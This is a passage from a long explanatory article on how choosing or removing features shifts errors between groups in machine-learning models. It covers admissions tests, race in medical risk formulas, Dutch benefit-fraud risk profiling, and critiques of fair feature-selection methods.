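Removing a feature can also shift errors between groups, even when the other features already contain all its useful information. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study a spurious feature *s* that the other features determine completely. They assume noiseless linear relationships and fewer training examples than features. Many models then fit the training data perfectly, and the learning algorithm picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

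The example has three real features, *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, and the outcome is 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃. The spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and the other two features at zero, so the outcome is 2 and *s* is 1.

- Without *s*, the model gives *z*₁ a weight of 2. It gives *z*₂ and *z*₃ zero, because it has never had an example in which they varied.
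- With *s*, it is cheaper to give *z*₁ and *s* a weight of 1 each, as the squares sum to 2 instead of 4. Through *s*, the model now in effect has weights of 2, 2 and −2 on the three real features.

The second model happens to be right about *z*₂ but is badly wrong about *z*₃. Removing *s* therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in *z*₂ and helps a group whose members differ mainly in *z*₃. Khani and Liang prove that the relationship between *s* and the outcome isn't enough to predict the effect of removing *s*, so balancing the dataset until the two are unrelated doesn't guarantee that removal is safe.

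They found similar shifts in a neural network trained on 1,000 photographs of celebrities to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings.

| Wearing | Share of people | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
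| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy changed by one percentage point, but accuracy within groups changed by up to 26 points. Removing the earrings feature helped people for whom earrings were misleading and hurt those for whom they were a good clue. A model can also rely more heavily on one spurious feature after losing another. Removing hair colour but keeping earrings lowered accuracy for people wearing only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%.

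In a second experiment, Khani and Liang trained a model to detect toxic comments and removed 17 identity words, such as "gay" and "Chinese". The largest difference in accuracy between identities fell from 70.1 to 28.4 percentage points for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 for harmless ones. For comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on harmless comments but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Some of that fall may be due to faulty labels, as the human raters had labelled a comment calling someone gay as toxic.

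These effects should matter most when training data are scarce. In another experiment, on images of handwritten digits, the gap between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) gives a related result for two groups that share one linear model. An error in estimating the model's weights can harm predictions for one group more than for the other simply because the two groups' features are distributed differently.

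### Dropping admissions tests

When colleges decide whether to require the SAT or ACT, the two main US admissions tests, they are deciding whether to use a single feature. Critics of the requirement argue that many disadvantaged students never take the tests. Supporters argue that without the scores, colleges can't recognise strong applicants from schools they don't know. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) includes both arguments in one model.

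In the model, skill has the same distribution in both groups. Each feature, such as grades, references or a test score, equals true skill plus random error, and the features as a whole are less precise for the disadvantaged group. The model describes a best case, in which the college knows more than any real college does. It knows each applicant's group and how reliable every feature is, corrects for any systematic underrating, and admits the applicants with the highest estimated skill. It has places for fewer than half of the applicants.

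Imprecise features still hurt the disadvantaged group, because the college's estimates for its members stay close to the average and few reach the cut-off. A feature's precision is one divided by the variance of its error. If skill has a variance of 1 and a group's features have a total precision of *P*, the variance of the group's skill estimates is *P*/(1 + *P*). If total precision is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, the variances are 0.75 and 0.50. A college that admits everyone with an estimate at least one point above average will then take 12.4% of the first group and 7.9% of the second, although the groups are equally skilled. In the first loan example, approval rates were equal despite unequal precision only because the bank approved half of each group.

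If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average skill of admitted students in both groups. It raises the disadvantaged group's share of places only if it narrows the relative gap in how informative the two groups' applications are. If some students can't take the test, dropping it also lets them apply. Garg and colleagues prove that the disadvantaged group's share then rises if its access to the test was below a threshold, and falls otherwise. The threshold depends on all the other features and on the other group's access.

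They illustrated this with simulations based on students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997. The simulations used students' average grade after their first year as their true skill, and compared students from the richer half of high schools with those from the poorer half. Class rank was a less precise measure of skill for students from poorer schools, while the test was slightly more precise for them. Everyone in the richer group could take the test, but only 40% of the poorer group did. In one version that 40% was chosen at random, and in the other it was made up of students who judged their chances good enough to justify the cost.

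| Other feature available | Who takes the test in the poorer group | Average grade of those admitted, with test → without | Poorer group's share of places, with test → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | Random 40% | 3.38 → 3.33 | 23.7% → 35.7% |
| Class rank | Those with good chances | 3.42 → 3.33 | 40.8% → 35.7% |
| First-year college grades | Random 40% | 3.66 → 3.74 | 29.4% → 52.4% |
| First-year college grades | Those with good chances | 3.76 → 3.74 | 52.5% → 52.4% |

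Depending on the row, dropping the same test improves both measures, worsens both, or improves one and worsens the other. The result depends heavily on which students don't take the test. Almost everyone in the Texas data had a test score, so the researchers had to use hypothetical barriers to taking it, and they present the results as examples rather than advice to any college.

Evidence from real admissions has since supported the information argument more than the access argument. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) studied Dartmouth, an elite US college, before and after it made test scores optional. Scores explained 22% of the variation in first-year college grades, while high-school grades explained 9%. Scores also predicted first-year grades equally well for more and less advantaged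 students. After scores became optional, applications rose by 35%, but the share from disadvantaged students fell from 25% to 20%, so the policy doesn't appear to have removed a barrier for them in particular.

Disadvantaged applicants with high scores often withheld them, apparently unaware that the college judged scores relative to an applicant's background. Their chance of admission was 10.2% if they submitted their scores and 2.9% if they didn't. The comparison is observational, and applicants who withhold a high score may differ in other ways. Making a test optional also differs from removing it, because a college can draw conclusions from a missing score.

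*Test-Optional College Admissions* (Avery, Shi and Magouirk, 2025) used data from the largest US application platform and found that underrepresented students didn't apply to elite colleges at higher rates after tests became optional. But those colleges enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, especially students from lower-income families and those who were the first in their family to attend college. The gain in diversity seems to have come from how colleges chose among their applicants. Garg and colleagues' model holds that process fixed except for the change in features.

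The University of California went further and stopped considering scores. At its San Diego campus, the number of new students with maths skills below high-school level rose almost thirtyfold in five years, according to a university report cited by the Daily Bruin (2026). Disruption to schools during the pandemic could explain part of the rise. In a letter in May 2026, faculty members argued that grade inflation and AI had made grades and application essays too unreliable to assess how well prepared applicants are. If they are right, the test has become more useful even though it has not changed, because the other features have become noisier.

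A working group at UC San Diego has proposed a "Math Index" that would use school transcripts and past placement results to predict who will need remedial maths. The index would rely on some of the grades that faculty called unreliable in their letter. The university has also begun reviewing standardised testing and is due to report in February 2027, according to the *Statement from UC Academic Senate Chair Ahmet Palazoglu on BOARS undergraduate admissions review*.

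## What has feature choice done in medical and government systems?

Hospitals have argued over using race in medical formulas, much as colleges argued publicly over using admissions tests. Some formulas use race and others have dropped it. In the Netherlands, two public bodies excluded ethnicity and nationality from their systems for detecting misuse of benefits, but both systems still flagged some groups far more often than others. These cases are harder to interpret than benchmark experiments because features, labels and working methods often changed together.

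### Cancer models with and without race

After colorectal cancer surgery, doctors can use a patient's estimated risk of recurrence to help decide how closely to monitor them. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) tested how race and ethnicity affect these estimates. The study used records from Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group, for 4,230 patients who had surgery in Southern California between 2008 and 2013.

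One model left out race and ethnicity and used only other features, such as the stage of the cancer. A second added them and let their effect vary with the stage. Both flagged everyone whose predicted risk of recurrence within three years was above 5%. The cut-off is low because missing a recurrence does much more harm than an unnecessary test.

| Group | Patients | Recurrence within three years | Recurrences missed, without → with race | False alarms among the rest, without → with race |
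|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,249 | 9.5% | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% |
| Black | 554 | 13.8% | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 937 | 13.0% | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 490 | 12.5% | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% |

Adding race mostly redistributed the errors. The overall share of missed recurrences rose only from 7.2% to 7.3%, but the rates in the table imply about ten more missed recurrences among White patients and nine or ten fewer among all other patients.

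Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. For example, its risk estimates became more accurate for Black patients. But the gap in false alarm rates between the best-served and worst-served groups grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. This is the clearest change in fairness between the two models, because it is the only reported gap whose confidence intervals don't overlap.

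Whether that matters depends on how much harm extra monitoring does. The researchers also calculated net benefit, which weighs both kinds of error together. Adding race raised net benefit for Asian and Hispanic patients and lowered it for Black and White patients. For Hispanic patients, closely monitoring everyone had a higher net benefit than using any of the models.

The study also tested a separate model for each group. These models missed a similar share of recurrences in every group, from 8.3% to 9.5%, but missed more recurrences overall than the model without race. The smaller groups probably had too few patients to train their own models well.

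This experiment isolates the effect of the feature choice well, because the patients, the other features and the statistical method stayed the same. It doesn't show what doctors would have done with the scores.

### When family history is unreliable

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied family history of colorectal cancer, a feature whose quality may differ between groups. A family history normally indicates a higher risk, but doctors may ask Black patients about it less often, and the patients may not know their family history. The data cover 77,836 people from the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), although a slightly higher share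 of them developed cancer within ten years.

Among White participants, those who reported a family history of cancer had 1.74 times the odds of developing it. Among Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98, so family history didn't help predict cancer for them. A model without race had to use the same weight for both groups, and it gave everyone with a reported family history 1.26 times the odds. Zink and colleagues then added race and let the weight on family history differ between the two groups.

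The model became only slightly better at ranking people by risk. Its AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and barely changed for White participants. But in the half of the test set with the highest predicted risk, the share of Black participants rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. That is about 1,600 more Black participants, in a test set of about 39,000 people.

Most of this shift comes from the model's general adjustment for race, since only a few per cent of participants reported a family history. The adjustment gave Black participants without a reported family history 1.38 times the odds of similar White participants. Zink and colleagues think this difference has several causes, including unequal access to screening and care.

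Underreporting also can't fully explain why family history didn't predict risk for Black participants. Those who reported a family history should still have had a higher risk than those who didn't. Underreporting could lower the odds ratio from 1.74 to 1 only if practically every Black participant without a reported family history had an unrecorded one. Incorrect reports, chance or other differences between the groups must have contributed. The pattern did hold after the researchers accounted for education, income and insurance. Their comparison therefore isolates the effect of adding race, but only partly supports their explanation of that effect.

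*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* (2024) reports a similar pattern for bowel cancer and advanced growths in the bowel. An automatic selection procedure kept family history in the model for European Americans but dropped it from the model for African Americans. In the model for both groups together, however, race itself added almost nothing.

Removing race had a much larger effect in a breast cancer study from December 2025, *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*. The model it examines helps doctors decide how often to screen a woman and whether to order extra imaging. Without race, the model predicted only 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred among Black women, and 28% too many among Asian women. The original model had classed 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer as being at intermediate or high risk,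 but the version without race classed only 47.5% that way. Among Asian women who developed advanced cancer, the share rose from 6.1% to 16.7% because the version without race overestimated their risk.

### Why kidney equations dropped race

The campaign to remove race from medical formulas, which these results seem to conflict with, began with formulas in which the use of race disadvantaged Black patients. The best-known example is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, a waste product, and a low value indicates disease. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), the older equations raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, based on the conjecture that they had more creatinine because they had more muscle.

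The adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, which delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. Suppose a transplant list accepts patients with an eGFR of 20 or below. A Black patient with an unadjusted value of 18 would have an adjusted value of about 21 and have to wait. In the breast cancer model, including race raises a Black woman's estimated risk and makes extra screening more likely. A rule that hospitals always or never include race would therefore hurt Black patients in one of the two cases.

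Spirometers, which measure lung function, have also long used race corrections. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* (2023) calls the history of this practice controversial. If the expected value for Black patients is set lower, the test can classify poor lung function as normal.

Dropping race from the kidney equation also has drawbacks. Khor and colleagues cite research in which equations without race underestimated kidney function more for Black patients than for White patients, and made the racial difference in kidney failure and death look smaller. They also cite cases where researchers replaced race with other features without losing accuracy for any group, including kidney equations that use a second blood marker, cystatin C. Where such a measurement exists and hospitals can afford it, using it seems better than keeping race or deleting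 it.

Some medical disparities come mainly from the label a model is trained to predict and have little to do with its features. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) describes an algorithm meant to find patients who needed extra services. Its label was patients' use of health care, which stood in for how ill they were, and it underestimated the needs of Black patients. Changing the features wouldn't have made health-care use a good measure of illness.

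### How three neutral features singled out Dutch students

Dutch students can get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO) used a risk score to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from home. The score had three features: type of education, age, and the distance between the student's address and the parents' address. Students in vocational education, younger students, and those who lived close to their parents got higher scores. DUO used fixed rules, not machine learning, and never included nationality or ethnicity in the score.

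The Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, describes the rest of the procedure. Staff worked down the list from the highest scores and decided at their desks whom to visit. For example, they passed over students in student housing and selected some who were registered with relatives or whose homes had many residents for the size of the property. DUO visited about 26,800 students and found misuse in roughly a third of cases.

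DUO didn't record students' origins, so it couldn't check whether the procedure affected some groups more than others. In June 2023, news media reported that students with a migration background were checked conspicuously often. The accounting firm PwC investigated for the ministry, but had to use the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood as a proxy for the student's own background. Statistics Netherlands later linked DUO's records to data on countries of birth, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, analysed the combined figures.

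Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues reanalysed the 2014 data in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). Several of them work at Algorithm Audit, so this isn't an independent check of the first analysis. They used a clustering program to divide the 214,599 students with a score into three clusters, based only on the three features and whether DUO had classed each student as high risk. They then estimated how many students in each cluster had a non-European background, meaning that the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

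| Typical students in the cluster | Share of students | Classed as high risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, usually far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students, closer to their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

If students of both backgrounds were equally likely to be high risk within each cluster, these figures imply that 28% of students with a non-European background were in the high-risk class, compared with 18% of other students. The clusters are broad, so the real gap was probably larger.

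Age had a less obvious effect than the other two features. DUO gave higher scores to younger students, and a non-European background was more common among those aged 23 or over, so age on its own should have narrowed the gap. But students with a non-European background were strongly overrepresented among 15- to 18-year-olds who lived within a kilometre of their parents. Someone who tested each feature separately could have missed this. In *DUO CUB bias analysis indirect discrimination*, Algorithm Audit attributes the bias in the score to type of education and distance.

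The gap might have been easier to defend if the features had predicted misuse well. But DUO's checks of random samples of students in 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education predicted it too weakly to be useful. Vocational students therefore got higher scores for their type of education without good reason. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only among students in higher professional education and at university, not among vocational students.

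DUO's ordinary inspection results would have been misleading on the same question. Algorithm Audit found more recorded misuse among students with a non-European background, and attributes this mainly to the extra inspections. Suppose that 5% of students in each of two groups of 1,000 misuse the grant. If the agency visits 300 students at random in one group and 100 in the other, it will find about 15 cases in the first and five in the second. A model trained to predict recorded misuse would rate the first group as riskier. Random samples avoid this problem because every student has the same chance of a visit.

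DUO calculated the scores only from the features and the points it attached to them, with no training labels, so the disparity in the scores can be traced to those features and points. DUO's scoring is a clear example of a disparity that arose without ethnicity as an input. The evidence is weaker on how much each feature contributed. Measuring that would require recalculating the scores with one feature removed at a time.

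The gap in home visits had other causes. PwC found that students in neighbourhoods with many migrants got more visits than their scores would predict, and Algorithm Audit found that manual selection reinforced the bias. Distance also counted twice, because it raised a student's score and staff could then use it again as a reason to visit. In a second letter, from May 2024, the Ministerie van OCW wrote that the linked data suggested an even stronger distortion than PwC had found. Of the students who formally objected to DUO's decisions, 86% had a non-European background.

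The government apologised for indirect discrimination and, according to Holstege and colleagues, announced €61 million in compensation. Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority also found the use of the score discriminatory and unlawful, because nothing objectively justified the three criteria. DUO has selected students at random since mid-2023. The minister considered this temporary, since random checks find less misuse than a working risk profile and disturb more innocent students. TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) reports that Dutch organisations are drawing up a technical agreement on test methods to help agencies check such profiles.

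### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Amsterdam took many of the precautions that DUO had neglected. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the project went.

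The model used 15 features, including applicants' assets, their earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age. It also left out postcodes because they could act as proxies for ethnicity. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the developers removed potentially discriminatory features after an advisory council of residents and interest groups objected to the use of applicants' year of birth.

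The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations and recorded whether an application had deserved investigation, which the city admitted was a subjective judgement. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the training data also differed greatly from ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

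The city tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports gives more detailed figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
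| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

If not being flagged is the favourable prediction, SPD and EOD are both about −0.18. But Dutch applicants fare worse in the last row, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The figures also imply that reviewers had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones to be worth investigating. This gap could mean that non-Dutch applications really did contain more errors, or that reviewers judged them more strictly.

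The model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals. It doesn't seem to have copied this bias from the city's caseworkers, because the city found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged (the second row of the table). It reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less to everyone else. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Because nationality wasn't a feature, reweighting could only change how the model used features associated with nationality. Some of those features may also be associated with having children.

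Adding savings to the group-only loan model improved both SPD and EOD, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it writes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The journalists also found that it flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

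Features, labels, reweighting and a change of applicants could all have contributed to these results, and the city's tests separate only some of them:

| Comparison | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First and reweighted models on the earlier applications | The weights on the training data | The gap by nationality almost disappeared |
| Reweighted model on earlier and live applications | The applicants, and possibly how reviewers judged them | The gap by nationality reversed |

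The first comparison isolates the effect of reweighting. In the second, the model and its features stayed the same, so the choice of features alone can't explain the reversal. The new applicants may have differed less by nationality, which would make a correction designed for the earlier applicants overshoot. The model probably produced too many flags because it had learned from data in which most cases deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags.

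Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about one applicant in ten, a 22% difference between women and men would be well within random variation. If it wrongly flagged one in five, the difference would be on the edge of statistical significance.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of feature choice. To do that, the city would have had to train a second model that added back a feature such as year of birth, and test both models on the same applicants. Leaving nationality and postcodes out of Smart Check didn't prevent a large gap by nationality, though the gap might have been larger if the city had included them.

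The city's account of the pilot is more favourable than the journalists'. Openresearch.amsterdam says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports got its figures from the city, which ran the calculations itself because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so there was no comparison group from the same months. That weakens any claim that the model did better or worse than the caseworkers would have.

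The alderman in charge stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't be sure that the model didn't discriminate. The city had spent roughly €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications without the model, although the city's analysis had found that their screening was biased against women and Dutch nationals.

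## Can a feature subset be chosen to make a model fairer?

Amsterdam removed features from Smart Check by hand, because people considered them sensitive or feared they were proxies. Researchers have tried to automate such decisions with methods that select features for fairness as well as accuracy. These methods can narrow the measured gaps between groups. But a method that rewards small gaps may choose features so uninformative that the model makes the same prediction for everyone, which seems to have happened in a published experiment on the German Credit dataset.

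### Admitting features by independence tests

Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, ask which features a team can add to a model without giving the sensitive attribute a new way to influence the predictions. The team first declares some features "admissible", meaning that the sensitive attribute is allowed to influence decisions through them. For a loan, the researchers suggest its type and duration, which reflect the applicant's own preferences. They call a model causally fair if changing the sensitive attribute while holding the admissible features fixed would not change the distribution of its predictions.

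Their basic algorithm, SeqSel, tests all the other features in two phases:

1. It admits a feature that is independent of the sensitive attribute, either outright or among people who match on some of the admissible features.
2. It tests the rejected features again, this time against the label. It admits a feature that doesn't help predict the label once the admissible features and those from phase one are known. An ideal classifier would ignore such a feature, so it could do no harm.

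The output is a list of features, which the team can use to train any ordinary classifier.

Suppose that in the earlier loan example, 80% of borrowers with high savings and 20% of those with low savings own their home, in both groups. Then 62 people in the privileged group and 38 in the unprivileged group are homeowners. If the bank declares savings admissible, SeqSel also admits home ownership, because it is unrelated to group among people with equal savings. Otherwise, home ownership fails both tests, because it is related to group and to repayment.

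Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that whether a feature is acceptable shouldn't depend on how someone has classified another feature. Their algorithm, FairCFS, needs no list of admissible features. It looks for the label's Markov blanket, a set of features that makes all the others useless for predicting the label, and for the sensitive attribute's Markov blanket. It then selects features from the first blanket that are independent of the sensitive attribute given the second. They report that it was about as accurate as eight other selection algorithms on seven datasets, and fairer. But a feature can meet the independence condition and still be a proxy for the sensitive attribute. If sex affected income only through occupation, income would be independent of sex among people with the same occupation, yet a model that used income alone could reproduce much of the pay gap.

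A causally fair model can fail group fairness when an admissible feature differs between groups, although Galhotra and colleagues write that causal fairness implies group fairness. For example, the loan model that uses only savings is causally fair if savings are admissible, but its SPD is −0.40. The problem also came up in their COMPAS experiment, where they declared age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge admissible and observed a correlation with race that affected the classifier's fairness. People also disagree about which features should be admissible, as the next section shows.

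The other experiments used Adult, German Credit and two versions of a medical expenditure task. Models with all the features were the most accurate and had the largest gaps in error rates. Models with only the admissible features had small gaps but low accuracy. SeqSel kept the gaps small without losing much accuracy. When the researchers changed how strongly the sensitive attribute affected the outcome in the test data, SeqSel's error gap stayed at zero, while the gap grew by up to 15% with methods that alter the training data.

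Running many tests produces false alarms, so Galhotra and colleagues also developed GrpSel, which tests many features together and splits the group in half only if the group fails. GrpSel cut the number of tests from 525 to 81 on German Credit and from 125 to 23 on Adult. In simulated data with 1,000 rows and 1,000 features, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 47 harmless features, while GrpSel dropped fewer than five.

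Missing a proxy is a more serious error than dropping a harmless feature, and running fewer tests doesn't prevent it. Failing to find a relationship doesn't prove that there isn't one. With the 800 training rows the researchers used for German Credit and their significance threshold of 0.01, a simple correlation test would usually miss a feature whose correlation with age was well below 0.09. Several such weak proxies could together reveal a good deal about a person's age.

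The second phase is also riskier than the first, because Galhotra and colleagues' proof that its features are safe relies on an ideal classifier that ignores them. They found that some of these features did contribute to their classifiers' predictions, which they count as an advantage. A cautious team could stop after the first phase.

### Scoring features for accuracy and discrimination

Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, give each feature one score for its contribution to accuracy and another for its contribution to discrimination. They use mutual information, written *I*(*U*; *V*), which measures how much knowing *V* reduces the uncertainty about *U*. It is zero if the two are independent. With *Y* as the label and *A* as the sensitive attribute, the scores for a set of features *X* are:

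$$\text{accuracy}(X) = I(Y; X \mid A, \text{all other features})$$

$$\text{discrimination}(X) = SI(Y; X, A) \times I(X; A) \times I(X; A \mid Y)$$

The accuracy score is the information about the label that the team would lose by deleting *X*. The discrimination score is the product of three factors, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The first factor, *SI*, is the information about the label that *X* and the sensitive attribute have in common. The second measures how much *X* reveals about a person's group, and the third measures this among people with the same outcome.

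These formulas apply to sets of features. To divide the credit or blame among individual features, the researchers use Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in a formula's result when that feature is added to the set, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added.

The loan example shows how this works with SPD in place of the information measure. If the bank adds savings first, SPD goes from 0 to −0.40. If it adds savings after the group, SPD goes from −1 to −0.40, a change of +0.60. The average of these two changes is +0.10, so savings appear to make the model slightly fairer. The group's changes are −1 and 0, which average −0.50, and the two averages add up to the final SPD of −0.40. A bank that doesn't use the group as an input should leave it out of this calculation, and savings would then get the full −0.40.

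Finally, Khodadadian and colleagues multiply the discrimination score by a weight, α, which the team chooses, and subtract the result from the accuracy score. The table gives their scores for COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the value of α at which a feature's combined score falls to zero.

| Feature | Accuracy score (× 100) | Discrimination score (× 1,000,000) | α at which the combined score is zero |
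|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the charge | 0.17 | 1.39 | 1,240 |
| Gender | 0.42 | 1.68 | 2,480 |
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 | 2,940 |
| Prior offences | 3.61 | 5.05 | 7,160 |
| Length of stay in jail | 1.83 | 2.31 | 7,910 |

An α of 1 or 10 would make almost no difference, because the two scores are on such different scales. If a team raised α and dropped each feature once its combined score became negative, it would first drop the severity of the charge, which has the lowest discrimination score. Prior offences would be among the last features dropped, despite having the second-highest discrimination score. That may be a reasonable compromise, but the team has to choose α with no natural unit to guide it.

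The researchers checked the scores by retraining a neural network without each feature in turn. As the scores had suggested, removing age or prior offences reduced the difference between the predictions for Black and white defendants more than removing any other feature. In Langenberg and colleagues' COMPAS models, by contrast, adding prior offences made the models fairer. But those models used race as an input, which can reverse a feature's effect, and this one did not.

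The discrimination score can miss a gap completely. In the earlier example of a credit test that was less accurate for one group, half of each group would repay, so group membership carried no information about repayment. Every feature therefore has a discrimination score of zero, even though the test created an EOD gap of 0.30. Adding a feature also never lowers the score of a set, so the score could not fall when the rent records closed that gap.

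The method also needs a lot of data for each combination of values. Khodadadian and colleagues reduced the COMPAS data to five features with two or three values each. Together with race and the outcome, these give 432 possible combinations for 5,334 people, an average of about 12 each. With 20 features, most combinations would have no people in them.

Newer scores avoid some of this work. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) describes Shapley values as intuitive but says they require a lot of computation. It proposes comparing a model's fairness before and after shuffling one feature's values, or with and without that feature. A single score for a feature also hides differences between groups. *Evaluating Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Zawad and Washington, 2024) criticises traditional feature selection for overlooking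 that a feature's relevance may vary between subgroups, as family history's did in the cancer study.

### Searching for subsets with a small gap

A search can instead train a model on each candidate subset and measure its accuracy and fairness directly. Rehman, Nadeem and Malik (2022), in *Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, did this with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

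1. Write each subset as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every feature it includes, and start with 40 random strings.
2. Train a model on each subset and score it on held-out data.
3. Prefer the best strings, combine parts of them, and flip a few digits at random to produce new subsets.
4. Repeat with the new subsets.

Their first experiment minimised only the absolute SPD by gender and always included gender as a feature. Each arrow in the table points from the model with all the features to the model with the selected subset.

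| Dataset and model | Features | Accuracy | F1 | Absolute SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | 20 → 6 | 0.75 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.080 → 0 |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 20 → 5 | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.015 → 0.0004 |
| German Credit, support vector machine | 20 → 13 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0 → 0 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 14 → 7 | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.47 → 0.12 | 0.108 → 0.009 |
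| Adult, XGBoost | 14 → 2 | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.001 | 0.177 → 0.0007 |
| Adult, support vector machine | 14 → 6 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.26 → 0.0004 | 0.020 → 0.0003 |

Rehman and colleagues conclude that the genetic algorithm is effective. The first row seems to support this conclusion, since the gap disappears, F1 barely changes, and accuracy drops by only five percentage points.

### A perfect score on German Credit

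A bank could get the same figures without a model. German Credit contains 700 good risks and 300 bad ones. If the bank approves everyone, it is right about 70% of them, so its accuracy is 0.70. It approves every good risk, and 70% of its approvals are correct, so F1 is:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.70 \times 1}{0.70 + 1} = 0.82$$

SPD, EOD and AOD are all zero, as they are for any model that gives everyone the same answer.

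The selected logistic regression and support vector machine therefore probably approved everyone, or almost everyone. The results don't include approval rates, but if 70% of the held-out borrowers were good risks, the reported figures imply that each model turned down fewer than one in five of the bad ones, even allowing for rounding. The support vector machine had the same scores with all 20 features, so it was probably useless before the search began.

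Accuracy and SPD can't expose this failure when most people have the favourable outcome, and neither can F1, because it doesn't count correct refusals. F1 does reveal the problem on Adult, where a useless model predicts "no" for everyone. The selected XGBoost model had an F1 of 0.001, which implies that it found fewer than one in a thousand of the high earners. Its accuracy was still 0.76, because about 76% of the people in Adult have low incomes.

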